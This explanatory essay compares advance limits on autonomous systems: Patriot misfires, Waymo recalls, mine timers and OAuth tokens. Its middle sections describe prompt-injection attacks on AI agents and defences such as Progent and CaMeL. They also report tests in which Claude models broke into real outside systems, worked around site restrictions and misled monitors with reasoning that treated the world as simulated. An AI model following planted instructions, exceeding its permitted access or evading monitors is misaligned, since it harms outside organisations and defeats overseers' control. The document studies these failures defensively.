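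If there were two million encounters, two shootings would mean an error rate of one in a million. But the American batteries carried out only 11 engagements, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report (Hawley, 2007), and two of them, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. A crew deciding whether to trust the computer's warning needs to consider the 18% figure, which depends on what is in the sky as well as on how good the weapon is.

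An average of one in a million also covers aircraft with very different risks. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Tornado had a fault, unknown to its crew, in the identification system that should have answered the battery's signal and marked it as friendly. As the aircraft began its descent towards its base in Kuwait, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. For an aircraft on that path with no working identification, the chance of a mistake was far higher than one in a million. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

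Much of this was foreseeable, and somebody had often known about it:

- The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado followed the published route to its base, but whoever wrote the procedures hadn't taken the Patriot batteries' positions into account.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace. They also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
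- Training exercises had already shown that the main identification system performed badly. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that this had never led to a robust fix.
- Operational tests had shown that the Patriot could misclassify what it tracked, but Hawley found that this information never reached the operators' training.

Researchers disagree about why the knowledge didn't reach the people who needed it. Hawley blamed automation that designers had added without enough thought for its operators, and an Army culture that taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. *Machine Failing* (2024), which covers four case studies of software in military operations, argues that the Patriot's malfunction came from a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software, and that a better Army culture couldn't have prevented it. On either account, commanders in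 the field depended on assumptions they couldn't easily check, which other people had made years earlier.

Stricter enforcement wouldn't have saved the Tornado, because the rules allowed the shot. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American inquiry concluded the crew that fired had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The Defense Science Board recommended better limits, including safe corridors for returning aircraft, and more human control, including a bigger role for operators in decisions to fire. In the model's terms, corridors would reduce the number of friendly aircraft that come near enough to look like a threat.

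People without such automation make similar mistakes. Investigators suspect that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, according to reports in Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait*. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz confirmed as* (2026) reported that an American pilot had to eject near the strait on 4 December 2026 after another US aircraft targeted his F-16 by mistake. The Patriot cases show that an automated target profile can fail when the people who rely on it don't know what it will encounter, but they don't show that such profiles are worse than pilots.

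### Driverless cars inside their approved conditions

Driverless cars are a better-documented test, because American companies must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The standard J3016, from the engineering body SAE International, defines a car's operational design domain as the conditions under which its driving system is specifically designed to work. These can include places, weather, times of day and kinds of road. A highly automated car that leaves its domain must bring itself to a safe state without relying on a person to take over.

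Some accidents inside these domains involved bizarre events. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. In Phoenix that December, two cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an odd angle, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted where it would go.

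A limit-setter couldn't fairly be expected to foresee either event in detail, but several later failures involved things that every driver expects to meet. In late 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* identifies the affected software as releases from 20 August 2025 until a new version on 5 November. The software changed in August even though the roads and buses did not, so a limit-setter who knows how one version behaves can't assume that the next will behave the same way.

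On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and kept going, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from operating at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Waymo was able to narrow the cars' operating conditions within hours, although it was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May. But it narrowed them only after the incident had shown that the earlier limits were too loose.

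Freeway roadworks proved harder. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo cars drove past closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. Waymo suspended freeway driving, updated the software and resumed in late June. The company also made it easier for staff to remotely help a car that entered a construction zone.

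Roadworks were predictable, and road authorities had scheduled some of them in advance. Waymo knew, in effect, that its cars would meet construction zones, but it did not know how often they would fail to recognise one or treat another hazard as more urgent. Seven failures in one place on one day also suggest a shared cause, which the simple model leaves out. When many cars run the same software, a mistake by one is evidence that others will make it too.

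The problem came back in November. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways everywhere (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It also recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over how they handled closed freeway lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

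NHTSA also opened a query on 6 November 2026 into whether Waymo had fixed the school-bus problem, and stated that most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the corrected software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*. So a company may not be able to predict whether a failure will happen again, even after it has seen and studied that failure.

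Despite these cases, the cars' overall record is good. In 2025 Waymo's safety researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo has an interest in the result, but the comparison covers a lot of driving in specified places, which is the kind of evidence a limit-setter needs. It supports the view that a company can learn a bounded environment well enough to operate there without a person in each car. The comparison is weak evidence about freeways, because Waymo didn't open freeway rides to the public until November 2025.

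The comparison also can't show how much of the safety comes from the limits, because nobody has run the same software without them. And a car can be safer than human drivers overall but still handle some situations badly. On 23 January 2026, during the morning drop-off, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. NHTSA's *Investigation PE26001* notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. A careful human driver might have hit the child too, but the danger was easy to anticipate from the time and place, so a company could choose to keep its cars off such streets at drop-off time.

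### What an agent may meet on the open web

The firm in the earlier example kept its database agent off the open internet, but many agents can't do their work without access to it. An agent that looks for a cheap flight or compares suppliers has to read pages that nobody has checked beforehand.

The exposure model applies loosely here. The area is the set of sites the agent may visit, and harmful pages take the place of protected objects. Some are there at the start, and others are added or altered during the task. The probability p is the chance that a harmful page leads the agent to do something wrong. Limiting the agent to a few approved sites reduces the number of pages but doesn't stop their contents from changing. Strangers can post reviews on a shop's website or upload files to a code-sharing site, so an attacker can plant an instruction on a site that the firm has good reason to trust,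 even after the firm has checked it.

Attackers make p especially hard to estimate. A self-driving car company can learn a lot from past miles because other road users aren't usually trying to fool the car. But people who plant instructions for AI agents choose their wording to make the agent fail, and they can copy whatever works. Claude Code's strengthened classifier missed 7% of Apollo Research's attacks. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 52% chance of getting at least one through. A real attacker might do better by learning from each failure.

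Weapons have the same problem. The ICRC argues that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime settings because enemies can use hacking, false signals and other deception against them. The good safety record of driverless cars is therefore less reassuring about weapons or web agents than it first appears.

A limit-setter can partly avoid the problem by restricting what an agent can do in response to a page. If an agent can read the web but has no access to passwords, private files or means of payment, then even a page that takes it over can't make it empty an account. The agent may still bring back false information, so whoever uses its report has to check anything important. If the agent must buy something, a small spending cap limits the loss, just as N limits the number of strikes. The firm then has to foresee the worst use of the agent's tools, which is far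 easier than foreseeing the contents of the web. This approach also depends on the agent being unable to get around the limits, and some agents have got out of their test environments.

The user of a munition can't make up for poor knowledge of the area by removing dangerous capabilities, as the limit-setter for an AI agent can by giving it read-only access. Foresight therefore matters more for a weapon than for an agent with carefully chosen permissions. But if an agent has broad permissions on the open web, its limit-setter has to predict both what it will read and what it will do.

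### What evidence would settle the matter

Accident reports are a poor measure of foresight because they mostly cover surprises that ended badly. To estimate p, investigators also need to know how many protected objects a system met and correctly left alone. The Defense Science Board knew how many sorties the coalition had flown, but it could only put the number of encounters "in the millions". Outsiders don't have even rough figures like these for most autonomous weapons.

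Organisations could test a limit-setter's foresight by having them write down, before each operation, what the system might meet inside the limits, in what numbers, and how it should respond. Afterwards, people who hadn't set the limits would compare this forecast with the sensor records. If surprises became rare, and stayed rare when the system moved to a new place or received new software, that would be good evidence that advance limits can control it. Surprises that recurred after the organisation thought it had fixed the problem, like Waymo's in construction zones, would count against relying on such limits.

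The amount of testing needed can be large. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent encounters, its error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. In the two-hour example, the munitions meet 30 protected objects. To keep the chance of any wrongful trigger below 1%, p would have to be no more than about 1 in 3,000, and showing this would take some 9,000 encounters without a mistake. Those encounters would also have to cover the weather, terrain and enemy tricks that might cause many mistakes at once.

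Testers could also measure how many wrongful strikes a supervisor prevents. After the 2003 shootings, the Defense Science Board, quoted by Hawley, recommended training Patriot crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". An army could run such exercises with the same weapon and limits, half with a supervisor and half without, and count the wrongful strikes. If supervisors prevented many of them, the ICRC would have strong evidence for requiring supervisors as well as limits. If they prevented hardly any, the case for relying on limits alone would be stronger, provided that wrongful strikes were also rare enough to accept.

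This experiment would be much cheaper with AI agents. A developer can record every page an agent reads, replay the same task hundreds of times and pay people to attack the agent. The developer would need to repeat the attacks on each new version of the model and let the attackers change their methods between rounds.

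## Whether limits on what an AI agent may touch hold

A firm that can't predict what its agent will read can still restrict what the agent can do. The rule for this is called least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* applied it to every program and user of a shared computer, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. The rule also helps after a misuse, because investigators have fewer programs to check.

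For an AI agent, least privilege limits both the type of target and the area. Whoever sets these limits has a big advantage over a commander, because software can establish exactly which tool an agent has called and with what inputs, whereas a munition's sensor may mistake a van for a radar vehicle. But an agent may look for a way around an obstacle, which a munition doesn't do.

### One tool call, step by step

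An AI model can't pay a refund directly. It can only write a request, called a tool call, that names a tool and gives its inputs. A separate program carries out the request. Engineers can put a policy checker between the model and that program, and the checker doesn't need to understand anything the model has read.

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds under this invented policy:

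1. Allow the agent to look up an order if it belongs to the customer who wrote in.
2. Allow a refund if that customer paid for the order, the amount is no more than the price or $100, and the money goes back to the card that paid.
3. Ask a member of staff if a refund is over $100 but meets the other conditions in rule 2.
4. Allow a reply if it goes to the customer who wrote in.
5. Block everything else.

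A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived broken. The model looks up the order and proposes a tool call that would refund $60 to the customer's card. The checker compares the call's arguments with the rules for the refund tool. It takes the price and card number from the shop's order database rather than from the model, because otherwise the model could satisfy rule 2 by giving a false price. Some checkers also track whether each argument came from the user, a database or an outsider's message.

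All the conditions hold, so the checker passes the request to the payment program. For a $150 coffee machine, it would refer the request to a member of staff. If it blocked the request, the model would get an error message and could try something else.

Rule 5 makes refusal the default, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. If the shop forgets to list a tool that the agent needs, refunds stop and someone soon complains. If the shop instead allowed everything except a list of banned acts, it might never notice that it had left an act off the list.

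### What the policy stops and what it allows

Suppose a message about a broken kettle contains a hidden instruction to send the refund to a different account. The model follows the instruction and proposes the payment. The checker compares the account with the card on the order and blocks the call because they differ, so it doesn't need to recognise the message as an attack.

But the policy also allows the agent to give a stalker his former partner's address. Suppose he buys a small gift from her wish list, and the shop sends it without showing him where she lives. He then writes to ask where the parcel went. The agent looks up the order, which rule 1 allows because the order is his, and replies with the delivery address, which rule 4 allows because the reply goes to him.

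The shop could prevent this by hiding delivery addresses from the agent, which can pay refunds without them. But the agent then couldn't help a customer whose parcel went to the wrong house.

Narrower permissions don't help if the customer lies about the kettle to get a refund, because paying refunds is the agent's job. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Progent* that their own system also can't stop attacks that use only the permissions a task requires. In their example, an attacker tricks an agent into favouring the attacker's product over other valid options. A cap on total refunds would at least limit the shop's losses.

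### Progent and permissions that change during a task

A shop whose agent does the same job every day can write one policy for it. A personal assistant's job changes with each request, and few users would write a new policy every time. Progent has a language model write the policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an outsider could have planted. A checker that contains no AI model then enforces the policy.

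In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarize the user's recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the language model proposes a wider policy that also allows reading messages and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the policy to allow posts only to that name.

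One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the checker blocks the attempt. The planted text might also fool the model that writes the policies into proposing a rule that allows email. To guard against this, Progent compares each new policy with the old one. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if:

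A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A new policy needs no approval if it still blocks every call that the old one blocked. A solver, a program that decides logical formulas, checks this for every tool. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval, even if it also removes some permissions.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on a benchmark from *AgentDojo* (2024), which simulates office work, Slack, banking and travel booking. It has 70 tools, 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. In the office setting, a user might ask how many appointments they have today, while planted text is meant to make the agent send the attacker a security code. The tasks and goals combine into 629 security tests, according to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026). Researchers measure how often the attacks succeed and how often the agent completes the user's task.

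Progent, a defence, cut the share of attacks that succeeded against an agent running on GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many of its users' tasks as before.

However, this result doesn't show how well the rule about expansions works, because Shi and colleagues set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. The low rate therefore came mainly from the language model writing sensible policies. The initial policy alone cut the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

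That person was probably more careful than most users, who approve almost everything. But only 6% of the proposed policy changes were expansions, so Progent would interrupt a user much less often than a system that asks before every command. The 1.0% result is more encouraging for supporters of limits without supervision, because it doesn't depend on anyone reading a prompt.

Progent did slightly worse on a second benchmark, ASB, where it cut successful attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Rules that Shi and colleagues wrote by hand stopped them all, but the researchers knew which tools to trust. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects more generally that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that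 people make mistakes when they write them.

### CaMeL and the source of each piece of data

The refund policy failed to protect the woman's address because it checked each tool call separately and didn't track what information the agent was passing on. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, tracks that information.

*CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains how the original works. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material, such as emails and web pages, and extracts what the program needs. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels every value with its source and who may read it, and checks these labels against a policy before each tool call.

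In the gift example, somebody at the shop would first have to think of labelling the delivery address as readable only by the warehouse and the courier. CaMeL could then enforce this rule by blocking the program's call when it tried to put the address into a reply to the buyer.

Planted text can't change the plan, because the planning model never receives it. It can still corrupt the data, for instance by giving the quarantined model a false account number to extract. The label would show that the number came from a customer's message rather than from the order database, so the shop's policy could block the payment.

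This separation makes the agent less flexible, since the planning model can't respond to something it hasn't read. If a user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, the planning model has to write the program without access to the list.

Researchers disagree about how much this reduces an agent's usefulness in practice. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while the agent did about as well at its tasks as it did without CaMeL. Shi and colleagues, who built a rival system, say that CaMeL makes agents less useful. A later comparison of ten defences, described below, supports their claim. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies CaMeL to teams of agents, predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

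*CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events, so that software can verify a plan before the agent carries it out. This kind of check suits harms that arise from a combination of permitted steps. For example, a shop could forbid the agent to reply to a customer after looking up someone else's address, but the shop would have to foresee that this combination is dangerous.

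### Attackers who adapt

AgentDojo's standard attack uses fixed wording, so a defence can score well by recognising that wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an automated attacker that revises its planted text according to whether earlier versions worked. The attacker is not told which defence it faces. The study tested ten defences on five AI models, all small or old by late 2026 standards.

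The table shows how often attacks succeeded on one of the models, GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters what the agent reads | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filters what the agent reads | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filters what the agent reads | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts tool calls to a plan, and has a model look for planted instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

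The adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% of the time with Progent. Progent's rate was far lower than the filters' but well above the 1.0% that Shi and colleagues had measured with a different model and attack. Among the defences that had nearly stopped the fixed attack, Progent was the only one against which adapting didn't help the attacker.

The filters did badly because they have to recognise an attack, and an attacker can keep rewording it. Progent and CaMeL restrict what the agent can do once an attack has reached it. Ma and colleagues explain that rewording can't defeat CaMeL, or a newer system called ROPE, as long as the systems' policies are correct. ROPE lets the agent use a sensitive argument, such as the recipient of a payment, only if its value can be traced to the user. Ma also led the work on ROPE, so independent tests would be useful.

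These limits also stopped the agents from doing some of their legitimate work. With no attack under way, DRIFT cut the share of tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. Progent and ROPE lowered completion by at most seven percentage points. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced task completion more than any other defence on four of the five models. A firm may well switch the limits off if its agent stops finishing a third of the tasks it used to finish.

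The attacks succeeded more often when the user's request was vague. Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks by how much the user had left open. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" specifies everything. A request to pay the bill in a certain file specifies the action, but the agent must get the amount and recipient from the file. A request to do everything on a to-do list leaves even the action open. On requests of this last kind, the adaptive attack got past each of the three filters about half the time on GPT-4o-mini.

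Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept successful attacks at or below 11% for all three kinds of request. But with the vaguest requests, Progent and DRIFT often limited the agent to reading. A read-only agent can't forward an inbox to a stranger, but it also can't pay the bills on a to-do list. Least privilege depends on somebody knowing what access the task needs, and a user who writes "do everything on my list" hasn't determined what access that requires.

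Newer models may need less protection from well-known attacks. The fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence. Limits also help better models. In Shi and colleagues' tests, adding Progent cut the success rate of attacks against Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8% to 0.5%.

### How many permissions agents don't need

The agents in these experiments start with more tools than each task requires. AgentDojo's office setting has 24 tools, and an agent that counts today's appointments probably needs one or two. It is unclear how far this is true of the agents firms use, because there seem to be no good published figures on how many unnecessary permissions those agents have.

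Firms could collect these figures from their own records. If an agent held 40 permissions and used ten of them in three months, the firm could withdraw the other 30 and count how many legitimate tasks then failed. Some of those permissions would turn out to be needed, such as one that the agent uses only for the annual accounts.

Counting unused permissions can mislead, though, because permissions differ so much in what they allow. Thirty unused permissions to read public timetables matter less than one to delete customer records. A rule that lets an agent run any Python program, like those many Claude Code users had written, counts as a single permission but sets almost no limit. It would be more useful to assess the worst an agent could do with its unused permissions.

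### A boundary that was open

Progent and CaMeL mainly protect an agent from outsiders who try to redirect it. In 2026 Anthropic described incidents in which no outsider had planted anything and the engineers were wrong about where the boundary around the agent was. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published that September, covers seven test runs in which Claude models broke into real computer systems.

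The runs were security exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. Each model had to break into a fictional target and find hidden data. Each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its released products.

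Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to that of the fictional target. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts, but stopped when it realised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems, after it was unable to abort its task.

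The statement that there was no internet access described a barrier the engineers believed they had built. It didn't enforce a limit or forbid the model to do anything. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about whether models obey limits, but much better evidence that an enforced limit needs testing. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

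An open boundary is hard to notice because the agent keeps working. Anthropic didn't find the January 2026 run with the early version of Opus 4.6 until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 runs, had missed it. A much wider search of about 481 million records found no further cases as serious. Engineers could catch this kind of mistake earlier by having a program inside the test environment try to contact an outside address before each run and cancel the run if it gets an answer.

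The first search had found six of the seven runs, or about one in every 23,500 runs it covered. But that average is a poor predictor of what a model will do when its task has no permitted solution. When Anthropic recreated such a situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always correctly described their surroundings as simulated before they acted, so they might behave better on real systems.

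### How well instructions hold

Anthropic also reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. Mythos 5 was harder to deter. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

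An instruction that restrains one model may not restrain another, whereas a closed network connection works the same way for every model. A firm that relies on limits set by instructions therefore has to test them again whenever it changes models.

Software that watches an agent can also fail if it relies on the agent's own account. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they were misled by the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. A checker like Progent's never reads the reasoning, so it can't be misled this way. Anthropic also found that its live monitors, which block an action as it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour, and that the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents the company studied closely.

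In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately left the internet connection open. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. With the connection open, staying within scope depended largely on the model's own restraint. The institute no longer turns on internet access by default in these tests.

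Less serious cases came to light in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It got around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages.

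Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases it had found to be minimal.

With the form, as with the shop's reply containing the address, the agent had a tool that could do harm and nothing stopped it from using that tool. If the agent only needed to read pages, a tool that couldn't submit forms would have prevented the submission. The limits on the page-fetching tool were enforced, but they failed because they didn't cover every route to the same page. Saltzer and Schroeder's paper had already addressed this problem with its rule that a system must check every access to every object.

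In several of these cases, Claude met a restriction and looked for another way to finish its task. Engineers can unintentionally encourage this. By default, when Progent blocks a call, it sends the agent a message to "try other tools or arguments" and continue with the user's task. That makes sense if planted text caused the call, because the agent should ignore the text and keep working. But if the agent's own plan caused it, the message encourages the agent to look for a way around the block. Progent can also end the run or ask the user, and either would be safer when an agent has tried to leave its permitted area.

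*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. One closed connection is easier to check than a long list of rules about websites. The shop could do the same with its refund agent, which needs the order database and the payment service but not the web. An agent that searches for cheap flights can't work without the web, so its owner has to get the detailed rules right.

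## Whether time limits work for mines and for AI agents' credentials

A time limit is easier to enforce than most limits on what an agent may access, because an agent may find another route to a blocked web page but can't slow a clock on someone else's server. To be useful, the limit must end the danger when it expires, and it must expire before circumstances change much. Mines provide the longest record of how well this works, because states have put legal time limits on them since 1907.

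### Sea mines and the loss of control

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 covers automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Article 1 forbids laying unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour "after the person who laid them ceases to control them" (U.S. State Department text). It also requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings.

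The convention requires floating mines to become harmless within an hour after the crew that laid them loses control of them, for example by sailing away. A crew that stays with its mines can keep them live all day. For anchored mines, the convention limits location but sets no time limit, so they may stay live for years.

The convention applied only in wars where every country fighting had joined it. The article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* concludes that it has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, and that it effectively excludes modern mines that work without touching a ship. There is therefore little evidence of how well the one-hour rule worked at sea. The convention did influence customary law, however, and later rules share the idea that a weapon should stop working soon after people stop looking after it.

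### The 1996 rules for land mines

*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, gives armed forces two ways to control anti-personnel mines that they lay by hand. They can put long-lasting mines inside a marked and fenced area, monitor it, and clear the mines before leaving. Or they can in effect replace the guarding with a timer, by using mines that destroy themselves and have a backup that deactivates them.

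Guards, unlike timers, can also fail because an enemy attack drives them out. When that happens, the protocol releases them from the duty to monitor and clear the area, and the long-lasting mines stay live with nobody watching them.

Anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft deliver must have timers, presumably because soldiers can't fence off ground they don't hold. The protocol's Technical Annex requires at least 90% of activated mines to self-destruct within 30 days. It also requires each mine to have a backup, such as a battery that runs flat, so that at most one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

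If an army scatters 1,000 of these mines, up to 100 may still be live after 30 days, and one after 120 days. The backup therefore has to disable 99 of the 100 mines that the timers missed:

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

One way to measure the danger is in mine-days, where one mine-day is one live mine for one day. At the worst performance the standards allow, the 1,000 mines account for 30,000 mine-days in the first month. The 100 that fail to self-destruct add 9,000 over the next 90 days, and the one mine still live after that adds about 3,500 by the end of ten years. The total is roughly 42,500 mine-days, compared with 3.65 million for 1,000 mines that stay live for the decade. Even timers that only just meet the standards would remove almost 99% of the exposure.

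The protocol is weaker on anti-vehicle mines. Those delivered by artillery or aircraft need a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism only "to the extent feasible", with a backup that stops the mine from working when it no longer serves its military purpose. In 2025 the ICRC proposed a very similar rule for autonomous weapons that nobody can supervise.

### What clearance teams found in Kuwait

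American forces used self-destructing mines on a large scale in the 1991 Gulf War, five years before states agreed these standards. According to GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, the armed forces reported using about 118,000 of them, with timers set to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The Pentagon put the failure rate of the self-destruct mechanism at 0.01%, which implies about 12 failures.

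After the war, Kuwait divided the battlefield into seven sectors and hired contractors to clear them. In one sector, the American company CMS reported finding 1,977 US scatterable mines that had failed to destroy themselves. If its count was right, at least 1.7% of all the mines had failed, even without counting any in the other six sectors. That is about 170 times the Pentagon's rate.

The Pentagon disputed the data, and at least one figure looks wrong. CMS reported finding 746 artillery-delivered anti-tank mines of a type the Pentagon had recorded firing only 432 of. But most of the mines were Gators, which are dropped by aircraft. CMS found 1,046 of the 116,770 Gators used, or 0.9%, which is still about 90 times the stated rate.

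In its reply to a draft of the audit, the Department of Defense also complained that GAO confused unexploded ordnance with land mines and so implied a higher failure rate. That is a reasonable objection, to some extent, to the audit's long discussion of other unexploded munitions, but it does little to explain the 1,977 mines, because CMS counted mines separately from the nearly 118,000 other American duds it found. The Pentagon's own project manager for mines had visited the clearance operation and thought its records were thorough and accurate.

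A 1998 Army field manual also contradicts the 0.01% figure, warning that 2% to 5% of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended. That would mean 2,360 to 5,900 failures out of 118,000. The Pentagon could cite tests of almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground that left no live mines. The difference may come from the ground and the weather. Army manuals say the mines become less reliable on sand, slopes, snow and hard surfaces, and in Kuwait blowing sand buried some of them.

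Despite these figures, the mines might have met the 1996 standards. A failure rate of 1% or 2% is well within the 10% that the protocol allows at 30 days. The stricter standard counts only mines that still work after 120 days, and many of the duds may never have armed or may have had flat batteries. GAO found no US casualties that military records attributed to American mines, although mines or munitions of unknown type caused 142.

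But a dead battery doesn't make a mine safe to handle. CMS staff described what they believed were Gator duds exploding with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the desert heat. A farmer can't tell which mines are harmless, so somebody still has to clear the field. Bomb disposal teams don't completely trust the timers, so they normally wait 22 days before dealing with Gator duds. That is the longest timer setting plus about half as long again for safety.

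### Why most states still chose a ban

In December 1997, 122 states signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines, though some have since left it. Its preamble, reprinted in National Academies Press' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, describes mines that kill or maim hundreds of people every week, mostly civilians, and have severe consequences for years afterwards. The treaty also bans self-destructing mines, although they would cause much less of this long-term harm. According to Human Rights Watch, the United States had wanted exceptions, including the right to use long-lasting and self-destructing mines in Korea.

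A timer does not reduce the harm a mine can do while it is live. A child who walks into a minefield on the second day of a 15-day setting is in as much danger as one who walks into a field of mines that have no timer.

A ban is also easier to check than a failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days, testers would need to test about 3,000 mines in conditions like those of a real battlefield and find none still working. Under a total ban, an inspector who finds anti-personnel mines in an army's weapons store doesn't need to test any of them.

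States chose a ban because they judged that even a short period of indiscriminate danger was too much, and campaigners now argue something similar about autonomous weapons that target people. The ban therefore doesn't prove that time limits fail.

### How an agent's credential expires

An AI agent's access to a service can have a time limit too. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets one program use another on a person's behalf without being given the person's password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines an access token as a credential with attributes "such as scope and lifetime", which are what the token lets its holder do and how long it works.

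The user logs in and approves the access. An authorization server then issues the token, and the agent sends it with every request. The service checks the token before acting on the request. Some agents also get a refresh token, which they can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires.

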